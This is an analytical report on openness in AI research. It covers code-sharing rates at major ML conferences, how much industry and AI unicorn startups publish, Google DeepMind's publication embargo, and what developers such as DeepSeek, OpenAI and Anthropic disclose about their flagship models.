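| Conference | Coakley and colleagues, points a year | Hicsonmez and colleagues, points a year |
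|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 4.9 (2019–2024) | 4.2 (2021–2024) |
| ICML | 1.4 (2023–2024) | 1.9 (2023–2024) |
| ICLR | 0.0 (2022–2024) | 0.0 (2022–2024) |

Both studies therefore show that sharing at ICLR had stopped growing by 2022, well before the supposed decline of 2025. The five-conference average that Coakley and colleagues report kept rising, partly because sharing at NeurIPS, AAAI and IJCAI was still increasing by four or five points a year.

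The two studies differ much more on how many papers share code. In 2024, Hicsonmez and colleagues could download code for 49% of papers at the three machine-learning conferences, compared with the other study's 69% at five conferences. The venues account for some of the difference, but the definitions probably matter more. The higher figure counts papers whose code is only in supplementary files or whose link is dead, and the lower figure does not. The lower figure also includes theoretical papers in the total, though these are too few to matter much. Paper2Code, which describes a system that writes code from papers, looked for links only in the abstracts at the same three conferences in 2024 and found them in 20%.

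The stricter measure is more useful to someone who wants to build on a paper. By that measure, code sharing at the three machine-learning conferences rose from 38% in 2021 to 49% in 2024 and stayed there in 2025 rather than declining, subject to the doubt about NeurIPS.

### Whether checklists made a difference

Conference organisers have tried to encourage sharing with reproducibility checklists, which ask authors whether their paper includes the details others need to repeat the work. NeurIPS introduced one in 2019, AAAI and IJCAI followed in 2021, and ICML in 2023. ICLR has invited authors to add an optional reproducibility statement since 2022.

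Coakley and colleagues compared the trend before and after each of these changes for all seven items at all five conferences. Improvement was faster afterwards in 15 of the 35 cases, which is no better than chance. Nine of the 35 are not a fair test because the checklist did not cover the item. Without them, improvement was faster in 12 of 26 cases, which is still no better than chance. For open code, growth became faster only at IJCAI.

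Hardware is the exception. At NeurIPS, the share of papers describing the hardware used grew by less than one percentage point a year before the checklist and by almost 12 points a year after it. Authors can add that information in a sentence without disadvantaging anyone, whereas releasing code takes work and may help a competitor. Checklists may be good at getting authors to report information they were already willing to disclose.

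The comparison is not a strong test of whether checklists increase sharing. The trend after ICML introduced its checklist is based on only two years of data, and a conference where most authors already share their data has little room to improve. Authors could also have moved between conferences because of the requirements.

Checklists may also have little effect because reviewers seldom look at code. NeurIPS and ICLR encourage authors to submit code but don't require reviewers to read it. Hicsonmez and colleagues oversaw 74 submissions as area chairs at recent computer-vision conferences, and only 16 included code. Those 16 received 48 reviews, of which two mentioned the code, and only to thank the authors for the effort.

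They propose a lighter check that companies could accept more easily. Authors would submit their training logs, the model's outputs and the code that computes the scores. Reviewers could then confirm that the reported numbers match these files without seeing the model or the training code. In a trial with five experienced reviewers, a short scoring script took about five minutes to check, and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. The check would catch careless mistakes, but a dishonest author could forge the logs and outputs.

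### Industry authors and code release

Older research found that companies share less. In *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*, Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) sampled 565 NeurIPS papers from 2021 or earlier, of which 94 presented a new model. Code had been released for 69 of those 94. The researchers then used logistic regression to estimate how the odds of release (the chance of release divided by the chance of no release) change with the fraction of authors from industry.

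The coefficient on the fraction of authors from industry was −1.52, so going from no industry authors to only industry authors multiplies the odds of releasing code by e^(−1.52), or about 0.22. All-academic teams released their code 81% of the time, which is odds of about 4.4 to one. Multiplying by 0.22 gives odds of just under one to one, or a 49% chance of release, for all-industry teams. The gap of 32 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.035), but only 25 papers in the sample lacked code, so the result could have changed considerably if a handful of teams had decided differently.

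Coakley and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They compared academic papers with papers with at least one industry author, separately for each item, conference and year. Academic papers did better in 177 comparisons and industry papers in 200, with one tie. Industry papers have done better more often than not since 2018.

But these totals combine all seven items, and code doesn't follow the general pattern. In 2024, academic papers had the higher rate of open code at all five conferences. Industry papers did better at describing how they divided their data, and at most of the conferences they also did better on open datasets and experimental setup. The older finding about code therefore still holds in direction, but the gap could now be very small, because the published comparison shows only which group did better in each case.

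The two studies also define industry differently. Coakley and colleagues would count a paper by nine Tsinghua academics and one Alibaba engineer as an industry paper, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues would count it as one-tenth industry. Such mixed teams would narrow any gap between universities and companies. In health research, *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide* (2026) puts mixed teams in their own category and finds that industry papers share code slightly less often than academic or mixed ones.

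Industry's share of conference papers has fallen since peaking between 2018 and 2021. Coakley and colleagues suggest this may explain the better documentation. Companies may now keep commercially valuable work private and submit mainly projects that resemble academic research, for which they have little reason to withhold anything.

The share of a company's papers that come with code can rise even as the company releases less code. Suppose a company completes 100 projects a year. At first it publishes 60 of them and releases the code for 30, a rate of 50%. Later it publishes only the 25 with no commercial value and releases the code for 20, a rate of 80%. The number of projects it leaves unpublished has risen from 40 to 75.

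This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A good test would need a record of what companies chose not to publish. It is also unclear whether companies publish fewer papers than before. The five conferences accepted 6,616 papers in 2021 and 12,026 in 2024, so the number of industry papers would have fallen only if industry's share had dropped by almost half.

### China's share of papers without code

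Neither of the large studies breaks its results down by country. Coakley and colleagues leave a regional breakdown to future work, and Hicsonmez and colleagues report no countries or affiliations. Besiroglu and colleagues noted which papers in a sample from NeurIPS 2021 had a coauthor from a Chinese AI laboratory, but their analysis of code release considers only industry authorship, the number of authors and the year.

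China's share of the papers without code has therefore not been measured, and it could be well above or below the country's share of all papers. Suppose China had a third of the papers in 2024, when 31% of all papers lacked open code. China would then account for 27% of the papers without code if Chinese authors withheld it for 25% of their papers, and 40% if they withheld it for 37%. The published figures don't rule out either rate.

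Research in other fields offers only weak evidence. *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026) finds that transport papers with a first author in Asia were less likely to have code available than those from any other region, after allowing for the journal and topic. But Asia includes many countries besides China, and transport researchers have different habits from people who publish at NeurIPS.

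*Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues, 2026) is more useful as an example of method. The researchers used a language model to search 3,967 medical papers for shared code and record the country of each first author's institution. China had the most papers, with 32.4%. Only 12.2% of the papers shared code, and the highest rates were in Finland, Belgium and Israel. The researchers checked 500 articles by hand and found that the model had handled repository links correctly 92.3% of the time.

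An analyst could do the same for the AI conferences with data that are mostly public. Coakley and colleagues have released the language model's answer on each item for every paper, along with the supporting text. For the question about academic and industry authors, that text should often contain institution names or email addresses, which reveal the country. Where it doesn't, the analyst could use their published code to download the papers again. Asking the model one more question about all 56,800 papers would be cheap, since they put the cost of the input at about $222.

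The next step is to assign each paper to a country. *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race* (2025) did this for NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR to compare rich and poor countries. It uses fractional counting by institution and looks up each institution's location. Manual corrections are included because automatic lookups can misplace international companies, for example by counting Microsoft's Beijing laboratory as American.

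Missing affiliations could bias the result for or against China. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) relies on OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research papers. OpenAlex at first gave a country for the first or last author of only 42.6% of the papers in the sample, and 34.6% of those where one of these authors had a Chinese name. Searching the authors' profiles raised the two figures to 78.2% and 84.2%. Dropping the incomplete records instead would have removed a disproportionate number of Chinese papers. Taking affiliations from the papers themselves avoids much of this problem.

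The analyst could then compare how often Chinese papers lack code with the rate for other papers from the same conference and year, on similar topics and with a similar mix of university and company authors. Without this matching, a difference between countries might only reflect China's large number of university papers. The 2024 sample has about 11,000 empirical papers, a third of them Chinese, so a gap of two percentage points would be larger than chance alone is likely to produce.

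Errors by the language model are a bigger concern, especially if they are more common for one country. Researchers should test for this by checking a few hundred Chinese and non-Chinese papers by hand and trying to download the code. They should also search Gitee, a Chinese code-hosting site, as Sounack and colleagues' tool does, because leaving it out would make Chinese papers seem more closed than they are.

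## What company laboratories publish and what they hold back

More than half of the world's most valuable AI startups have never led a scientific paper. Chinese startups are more likely than American ones to have led one, but a company can publish often and still withhold its best methods and models.

### The unicorn study

These findings come from *Negligible participation in the scientific literature of AI unicorn startups*, a preprint that Quentin Loisel, Alejandro Sandoval-Lentisco and John Ioannidis posted on bioRxiv in July 2026. A unicorn is a private company worth more than $1 billion. In 2015 Ioannidis, who studies research practice at Stanford, was the first to question publicly why the blood-testing unicorn Theranos had no peer-reviewed studies behind its technology, which turned out to be fraudulent. Celina Zhao reported this in *Science*, and Roughly Daily's *Science is a cooperative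 enterprise spanning the generations* quotes her report at length.

The researchers identified 317 AI unicorns that existed at some point between 1998 and 2025. They searched for journal articles, conference papers, reviews and preprints from these companies, and kept only those with a company researcher as first or last author. The last author often heads the group, so either position suggests that the company led the work. This left 2,077 publications, 1,389 of them peer reviewed and 688 preprints. According to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*, 166 of the companies, or 52.4%, had none.

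Sixteen companies produced 59.9% of the papers and received 92% of the citations. OpenAI alone had 39.4% of the citations, the Chinese facial-recognition company Megvii had 26.6%, and Hugging Face had 6.9%. Of the 132 papers in the sample with over 200 citations, Megvii had 53 and OpenAI had 30.

Just 27 people at the companies account for nearly 40% of the author credits on the 132 highly cited papers, according to 网易's *全球317家AI独角兽调查* (2026). At OpenAI, eight people had five or more papers. Reports of the study compare this with OpenAI's workforce of about 4,500, which is a bit unfair because many of those employees don't do research. Still, because so few people publish so much, a handful of resignations could change a company's publication record.

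The most quoted figure is that the unicorns account for one in every thousand AI papers. They were involved in 950 of the 919,486 AI papers published worldwide in 2025. Herald Business says the companies led all 950, whereas 网易 says they led 534 and collaborated on the other 416. By 网易's count, the unicorns led only about 0.06% of the total.

Both figures are shares of a total that includes a huge number of papers few people read. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR together accepted about 12,250 papers in 2025, only 1.3% of that total. A group of companies could therefore have a tiny share of all AI papers but a substantial share of the important ones. The startups led 534 papers in 2025, up from 18 in 2016, though the number of AI unicorns also grew over those years.

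China has 40 of the 317 companies and the United States has 209. 网易 reports that nearly two-thirds of the Chinese companies have published, compared with fewer than half of the American ones. Zhao also writes that Chinese companies consistently published more than US companies.

The gap between the shares of Chinese and American companies that publish is based on a small number of companies. Nearly two-thirds of the 40 Chinese companies, or about 26, had published. If six of those had never published, the Chinese rate would have been 50%, about the highest the American rate could be.

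The companies may also be in different businesses. Megvii works on computer vision, a field in which Chinese startups have long published heavily. An older analysis, Plaintext Group's *Understanding Chinese Tech in AI Research*, found that Megvii and its competitor SenseTime produced a disproportionate amount of research for their estimated research spending. Part of China's lead in the unicorn study may therefore come from an earlier generation of companies rather than from those that now build large language models.

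### What a missing paper means

The study can't distinguish a secretive company from one that has nothing to publish. Many AI startups sell a product that runs on someone else's model, so they probably write few research papers.

The study also leaves out most of the companies with the largest research laboratories. Google, Meta, Alibaba and Tencent are publicly listed or belong to listed groups, so they are not unicorns. The researchers acknowledge that they would also have missed work that was shared only inside a company or whose authors did not disclose their affiliation.

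Blog posts and technical reports on company websites are also missing from the study. Avijit Ghosh, a policy researcher at Hugging Face, told *Science* that AI companies have embraced the "blogification" of research, announcing a model in a post and releasing code or data alongside it. Peer review can take months or years, a long time for a startup. A technical report could still have entered the study if the company posted it as a preprint. Anthropic gets 90.6% of its citations from preprints, according to 网易, whereas OpenAI and Megvii get most of theirs from peer-reviewed papers.

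Ghosh argues that whether a company releases enough code, data or weights for others to check the work and build on it matters much more than whether it publishes in a journal or on a blog. For example, Moonshot AI, a Chinese company in the sample, released the weights of Kimi K3, one of the strongest open models at the time, in July 2026, but a count of papers does not include that release.

Ghosh is right that counting papers is a poor way to measure openness. Only about half of the papers at the top machine-learning conferences come with downloadable code, so a blog post with working code can be more useful than a paper without it. But his argument applies only to blog posts with code, data or weights, and many have none of these. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reports on a study that found the industry withholding key information. Ioannidis's complaint that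 nobody can judge whether a company's claims are valid and reproducible applies to any announcement that outsiders can't check.

The omissions could distort the comparison between countries in either direction. A count of papers understates how much more open Chinese startups are if they release weights more often than American ones. But it exaggerates the difference if American startups put their reports on their own websites while Chinese startups post similar ones as preprints.

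Another problem is that the study counts everything since 1998, so a company that published in 2018 and then stopped still counts as one that publishes. OpenAI can therefore have 39.4% of citations despite the secrecy of its GPT-4 report, because researchers still cite papers from its more open years.

### Internal review at Google DeepMind

Companies that publish research usually review papers internally first. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI (Nolan, 2026, *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*).

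To see how these rules would affect a paper, suppose a DeepMind team finishes one in early May on a new way to train language models. Under the old custom, the team might post a preprint that month, submit the paper to NeurIPS in mid-May and present it in December.

Under the new rules, internal reviewers first decide whether the paper can be published. They may be reluctant to approve it if it reveals a commercially valuable technique or exposes a weakness in one of Google's products. The Financial Times reported that such work had become particularly hard to publish. If they approve the paper but consider it strategic, the embargo delays the preprint from May to November.

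The embargo could delay the conference version for longer. By November the team has missed the deadlines for NeurIPS and ICLR, the latter in late September. It submits to ICML in January and presents the work in July, 14 months after finishing it instead of seven. DeepMind could avoid most of this delay by letting authors submit during the embargo. NeurIPS keeps submissions confidential during review, so the paper could go in on time and become public in November, shortly before the conference. This would not work at ICLR, which posts submissions online during review.

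The two reasons for holding a paper back have different consequences. If DeepMind withholds a training technique, its competitors have to find it themselves, and the public loses little in the short run. If it withholds evidence of a weakness in its Gemini AI models, users lose information they could act on. The published papers would also make Google's products look better than they are, and readers could not tell from them alone that anything was missing.

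DeepMind said at the time that it remained committed to publishing research and that its updated policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research community. This is consistent with the Financial Times report, since a laboratory can publish many papers while delaying the few that its competitors most want to read.

### Did the rules drive researchers away?

Google DeepMind now has more trouble keeping its researchers. Zeki Data, a British company that tracks the AI workforce, analysed public information on 20,900 researchers and engineers at ten companies. It found that DeepMind hired about 12 for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two by the third quarter of 2026. Across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind accounted for 49% of the researchers and engineers hired in 2022–23, but for only 18.6% of those hired in 2025–26.

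Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules. Zeki's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the laboratory's main attractions. This is plausible, since many of its older staff came for open-ended research. One former engineer complained that people who thought they were joining a research laboratory suddenly had to build products.

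But the data don't show that the rules caused the departures. The two hiring ratios are more than three years apart, and the Financial Times report came between them, so the fall may have begun before the rules changed. The ratio can also fall because a company hires fewer people, even if the number leaving doesn't rise.

Five current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations, including large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, low morale, frustration over Google's position in the AI race, and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public.

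The leavers' destinations also make it less likely that the publication rules were the main reason they left. In the past 12 months, 25% of them went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Someone who left mainly to publish freely would be unlikely to choose OpenAI, which has withheld the training details of its main models since GPT-4.

The leavers' specialities fit the theory a little better. People who work on language models and multimodal systems (models that also handle images or sound) made up 19.2% of leavers but only 15.6% of joiners, while DeepMind gained ground in robotics and in machine learning for science. The embargo covers generative AI, so it would probably annoy these specialists most. But competitors also pay the most for them, so the same pattern could have appeared without an embargo.

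### Why companies publish or keep quiet

Google's 2017 paper on the transformer is the standard example of the risk of publishing. Google's competitors built their language models on the design it described, and Google seems to have earned little from the patents. Mohamed Abdalla, an AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, told *Science* that he didn't think anybody was paying Google for the parts it had patented.

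Nur Ahmed, an AI researcher at the University of Arkansas, contrasts AI with the drug industry, where patents can protect a discovery after its publication. If a competitor sells the same molecule, a chemist can identify it. A patent on a training method is much harder to enforce because competitors use the method on their own servers, and outsiders may not be able to tell from the finished model how it was trained. Applying for a patent also means describing the invention publicly, so a company that doubts it could enforce the patent may prefer to keep the method secret.

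This is why an argument from health research doesn't transfer easily to AI. Healthcare Dive reports that researchers who studied health startups concluded that transparent research does not threaten rights that patents protect. That argument works well for a company with an enforceable patent on a medical device, but less well for one whose main asset is a recipe for training models.

Investors evidently expect some benefit from AI patents, though. SCCEI's *China Leads the World in AI Patents*, from a Stanford centre that studies the Chinese economy, describes research that measured how much a company's share price rose on the day it received a patent, adjusted for movements in the wider market. In both China and the United States, AI patents were worth more than other patents, and the premium was largest in areas such as machine learning and language processing. This evidence weakens Ahmed's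 argument but doesn't refute it, because a patent can be valuable as a bargaining chip in a lawsuit without stopping anyone from copying a published method.

The transformer is also an unusual case, and companies can draw the wrong lesson from it. OpenAI released its first GPT model about a year after the paper and ChatGPT more than five years after it, so a six-month embargo like DeepMind's would have made little difference. To keep its advantage, Google would have had to hide the design for years and hope that nobody else developed something similar. Google has also benefited from publication, because it builds its own models on transformers and can use outsiders' improvements to them.

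An embargo makes more sense for smaller discoveries. Suppose a laboratory finds a way to cut its training costs by 10%, and competitors would work it out for themselves within six months. The laboratory would give up that lead by publishing at once, but would lose almost nothing by publishing after the embargo, and the authors would still get credit if nobody else had published first.

Recruitment is the main reason to publish. Researchers need papers to build a reputation outside the company, and a laboratory that lets them publish can attract people it might otherwise have to pay more. Of the 1,988 company authors in the unicorn study, 38% also had a post at a university or research institute, and a complete ban on publication would make these joint posts difficult.

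Publishing doesn't seem to improve a company's reputation with investors much. The correlation between a unicorn's valuation and its number of papers was 0.017, which is practically zero. 网易 also reports that companies with more funding were somewhat more likely to have published, but the link was weak. If papers help a startup financially, they probably do so by attracting staff, which the study did not measure.

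A company that publishes its research takes on all the disadvantage of helping its competitors but gets only part of the benefit. Companies might all progress faster if everyone published, but each has a reason to hold back its own work while reading the others'. Abdalla told *Science*, "The company's job is to advance money."

More publication is not necessarily good for the public either. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley, worries that AI research, whether published or kept secret, speeds up the arrival of models that could do harm, for example by supercharging cyberattacks. She objects to the pace of the research, which changing the publication rules would only partly address.

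### Chinese and American companies at ICLR

The large companies missing from the unicorn study appear in conference counts. ICLR 2026 has the best recent figures for individual companies. Google's figures below come from its own announcement, Google Research's *Google at ICLR 2026* (2026). The Chinese and other American figures come from BestHub's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five*.

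| Company | Papers | Oral papers | Orals as a share of its papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 137 | 6 | 4% |
| ByteDance | 124 | 13 | 10% |
| Google | over 95 | 7 | about 7% |
| Microsoft | – | 15 | – |
| Meta | – | 14 | – |

BestHub's national totals count joint papers more than once, but this should not affect the figure for a single company. Google's figure, which covers both Google Research and DeepMind, is a minimum. It is consistent with BestHub's ranking of US institutions by oral papers, which ends with Stanford at ten and doesn't include Google.

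If BestHub's figures are compatible with cnyes's total of 447 papers for Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Tencent, then Huawei and Tencent had about 186 between them. BestHub attributes 24.9% of China's output to companies, but that includes 130 papers from Shanghai AI Laboratory, a public research institute. Without them, the share is 22.3%.

When Plaintext Group did its study, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent had fewer papers at top venues than Microsoft and Google, but the group thought they could catch up if they spent more on research. Alibaba seems to have caught up with Google, at least at this conference. The conference accepted 5,357 papers, according to ICLR (2026), and Alibaba had about 2.6% of them and Google at least 1.8%, which is not a large difference. The total had grown by 45% in a year, from 3,704, so a company needed about 45% more papers to keep its share.

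There appear to be no comparable paper counts by company for NeurIPS 2025 or ICML 2026. Google led all companies in Paper Copilot's NeurIPS 2025 data, but those data count authors, not papers, so they don't show that Alibaba and ByteDance overtook Google in the few months before ICLR.

ByteDance is the most interesting case because it keeps its flagship models closed, yet its researchers publish about as much as Alibaba's. They publish valuable work, too. ICLR chose about 10% of its papers for oral presentation, compared with about 4% of papers overall.

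Universities probably contributed more than ByteDance to some of the 124 papers. A paper counts towards the company's total even if a university led it and only one author worked at ByteDance. Counting only first authors reduces Tsinghua's total at the same conference by almost half, and a similar reduction would leave ByteDance with about 65, which is still a lot for a company with closed flagship models.

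## What developers disclose about their flagship models

DeepSeek and Alibaba publish more about how they build their flagship models than OpenAI and Anthropic do, but much less about the models' risks. Meta, an American company that also released its flagship's weights, discloses almost the same mix of information as DeepSeek, so the difference may have more to do with releasing weights than with nationality.

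### How the Transparency Index works

Most of the comparable evidence comes from an index compiled by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities. The first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), scored ten developers on 100 questions about what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13, including Alibaba and DeepSeek for the first time.

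Each question, called an indicator, is worth one point. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators concern what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and money. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its size, abilities, risks and safeguards, and 36 concern what happens once people use it. Five companies earned the point for disclosing the size of their training data, but none earned the one for disclosing how far that data overlaps with the questions in their tests.

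Because all the indicators count equally, a company gets as much credit for publishing its terms of use, which all 13 did, as for publishing the compute used in its final training run, which only IBM and Writer did. Two companies with the same total can therefore differ greatly in how useful their disclosures are.

The researchers asked 23 companies to complete a report on their flagship model as of May 2025, and seven did. The researchers wrote the reports for six others, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Anthropic, using public documents and an AI agent that searched for anything they had missed. The other ten, including Microsoft, Baidu and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), declined or did not reply, and have no scores.

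Two researchers then scored each indicator separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 decisions and settled the rest by discussion. Each company saw its provisional score and could correct it or disclose more. This raised scores by 9.7 points on average, and by 19 for AI21 Labs, an Israeli company. Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the scores depend considerably on how much effort a company puts into the process.

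### The December 2025 results

| Company | Country | Flagship | Weights | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | United States | Granite 3.3 | Open | 95 |
| Writer | United States | Palmyra X5 | Closed | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | Israel | Jamba 1.6 | Open | 66 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude 4 | Closed | 46 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 2.5 | Closed | 41 |
| Amazon | United States | Nova Premier | Closed | 39 |
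| OpenAI | United States | o3 | Closed | 35 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 32 |
| Meta | United States | Llama 4 | Open | 31 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3 | Open | 26 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral Medium 3 | Closed | 18 |
| Midjourney | United States | Midjourney V7 | Closed | 14 |
| xAI | United States | Grok 3 | Closed | 14 |

The average score in 2025 was 41, down from 58 in 2024 and slightly above 37 in 2023. But the 2024 and 2025 averages are not really comparable, because only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. The researchers adapted 36 from the old list and wrote 55 new ones, and they made some indicators stricter. For example, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of several things its model could do, but now it has to list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have.

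The index also had four newcomers in 2025 (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI), which averaged 21.5 points. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49 and the fall about half as large. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% a year earlier.

However, some companies did disclose less in 2025 than in 2024. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and Stanford HAI notes that the company published no technical report for Llama 4. Measuring how much disclosure fell overall would require applying the 2025 indicators to the companies' 2024 documents.

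There appears to be no 2026 edition yet. Wan and colleagues (2026) have since published the 2025 paper in the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, but its scores are still for models from the first half of 2025.

The nine American companies averaged 43 points and the two Chinese companies 29. Much of the American lead comes from IBM and Writer, which sell mainly to businesses and don't compete for the most capable model. Without them, the American average is 31. Two companies are also too few to represent China. If Z.ai had taken part and scored 60, the Chinese average would have been 39. Wan and colleagues say some of their questions may reflect Western ideas of accountability. They also say they may have missed Chinese documents, although a Chinese speaker on the team did an extra search.

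Developers with open weights averaged 50 points in the index, and those with closed weights averaged 35. The gap depends on two open-weight companies, IBM and AI21 Labs, which averaged about 80. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, the most influential open-weight developers in the index, averaged 30, less than the closed developers.

IBM's score of 95 shows that a company can answer nearly all of these questions. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI or Google could do so with as little harm to their business. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model at $10 million, so it had much less to lose by explaining how it built the model.

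OpenAI and DeepSeek have similar totals but earned their points on different topics. The table below converts the percentages that Wan and colleagues report into numbers of indicators.

| Topic (indicators) | DeepSeek | Alibaba | Meta | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How it obtained the data (12) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| What the data contain (5) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
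| Training compute (9) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Model design (4) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Risks (5) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Safeguards in the model (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Monitoring after release (7) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |

DeepSeek earned 10 of the 30 points on data, compute and design, while OpenAI earned 1. OpenAI earned 12 of the 17 points on risks, safeguards and monitoring, and DeepSeek earned 2. Anthropic's scores were close to OpenAI's in both groups. Google fits this pattern less well. It earned 5 points in the first group and 6 in the second, and scored no higher than DeepSeek on the single topic of risks.

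Meta earned ten points in the first group and three in the second, almost the same as DeepSeek. One reason is that anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters and examine its layers, so a company that releases them can hardly keep the design secret. All five open-weight developers in the index disclosed basic facts such as model size and architecture, while only one of the eight closed developers, Writer, did so.

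Both Chinese companies in the index released their models' weights, so the index can't separate the effect of being Chinese from the effect of releasing weights. A closed Chinese flagship such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max would be a better test, but the index has not scored one yet.

### Parameter counts and compute estimates

Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, finds that frontier laboratories have stopped reporting how many parameters their models have. For several of the most resource-intensive systems, including models from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the developers also withhold the training code, dataset size and length of training.

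Reported parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, but the largest models may still have grown, because the figure covers only developers who still disclose model sizes. Chinese companies are prominent among them. Moonshot AI, for example, announced in its launch post *Kimi K3* (2026) that its new model had 2.8 trillion parameters. A chart of known model sizes could therefore put Chinese models at the top even if American companies had larger ones.

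Outsiders can still estimate how much compute a developer used. If they know the model's size and the amount of training data, they can use a standard approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the number of arithmetic operations, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Processing each token takes about two operations per parameter, and calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

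DeepSeek's V4-Pro model has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. At 6 operations per active parameter per token, training took an estimated 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion, or about 9.7 × 10^24 operations. Using the total parameter count instead would make the estimate about 33 times too high. The estimate is approximate because it leaves out failed runs, later training stages and the extra computation needed to process long texts.

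This method doesn't work for a model whose size is secret. Analysts can instead multiply the number of chips by the training time, the maximum speed of each chip and the fraction of that speed the developer probably achieved. Suppose a company ran 100,000 chips for 90 days, each capable of 10^15 operations a second. If it achieved 40% of that speed, it used about 3.1 × 10^26 operations. If the true fraction was between 30% and 50%, the total was between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26. Analysts may also be wrong about the number of chips or the length of the run.

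Stanford HAI concludes from independent estimates like these that training compute is still rising. The trend is more reliable than the figure for any one closed model. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about training compute for the models with the highest estimates from Epoch AI, a research institute.

### DeepSeek's V4 report and the American documents

Chinese technical reports can say a lot about method. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for example, describes both V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash in enough detail for an experienced team to build something similar.

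Both models use a mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of many small networks, called experts. Each of V4-Pro's 61 layers has one expert that every token uses and 384 others, from which the model selects six for each token. DeepSeek also explains how V4 handles texts of up to a million tokens. The model combines the memory entries for earlier tokens in groups of four or 128, depending on the layer, instead of storing one entry per token. As a result, V4-Pro needs a tenth of the memory that DeepSeek's previous model needed to store a million tokens of text.

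DeepSeek is similarly specific about training. It names the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the parameters) and gives the learning rates, which determine the size of each update. V4-Pro's learning rate peaked at 2.0 × 10^-4 and fell to a tenth of that by the end.

The report also describes sudden jumps in the models' error during training, which recurred even after DeepSeek restarted from an earlier point. DeepSeek traced the jumps to extreme values in the expert layers, which the process of choosing experts seemed to make worse. It found that choosing experts with a slightly older copy of the model's parameters made training more stable. This added about 20% to the training time while it was on, so DeepSeek activated it automatically after a jump and later switched it off. DeepSeek admits that it doesn't fully understand why the technique works, but competitors could save a lot of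 money by copying it.

After the main training, DeepSeek made separate specialist models for subjects such as mathematics and coding. It first trained each on good examples, then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. Finally, it combined more than ten specialists into one model by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of others. The new model, the student, writes its own answers, and DeepSeek compares its probabilities for every possible next token with those of the specialists, the teachers. Training reduces the total difference:

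L = Σ w_i × KL(student ‖ teacher_i)

KL measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and w_i is the weight DeepSeek gives to teacher i. DeepSeek explains what the weights are for but doesn't give their values with the formula.

DeepSeek says much less about the training data. It lists mathematics, code, web pages and long documents, and says it gave priority to scientific papers and technical reports. It also filtered out web pages that seemed to be automatically generated. But its section on data names no websites or datasets and gives no proportions, so nobody could reconstruct the training data from DeepSeek's description.

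The table below compares the V4 report with what Stanford HAI and Wan et al. found about the three American companies. The years show which study each entry comes from.

| Item | DeepSeek-V4 | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Layers, experts and attention in detail | Too little for a point in the index (2025) |
| Parameters | 1.6 trillion, with 49 billion active | No longer reported (2026) |
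| Training data | 33 trillion tokens, broad categories | Size withheld for several leading systems (2026) |
| Compute | Enough detail for an outside estimate | No amount given for the flagships scored (2025) |
| Training method | Optimiser, learning rates, reinforcement learning, distillation | Code and training duration withheld for several leading systems (2026) |
| Safety tests | No safety section in the table of contents | Results at release from OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Google (2025) |

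This comparison suggests that DeepSeek discloses more than OpenAI and Anthropic about its methods but less about risk. The safety entry is the weakest evidence because all three American companies have released newer flagships since the index scored them.

Outsiders may not be able to check the safety results a company publishes. OpenAI and Anthropic tested for risks before release and reported how well their safeguards worked, but neither published the code and prompts needed to repeat the risk tests. IBM was the only company in the index that published them. DeepSeek's account of its training method is also self-reported, though researchers can try the same techniques on smaller models.

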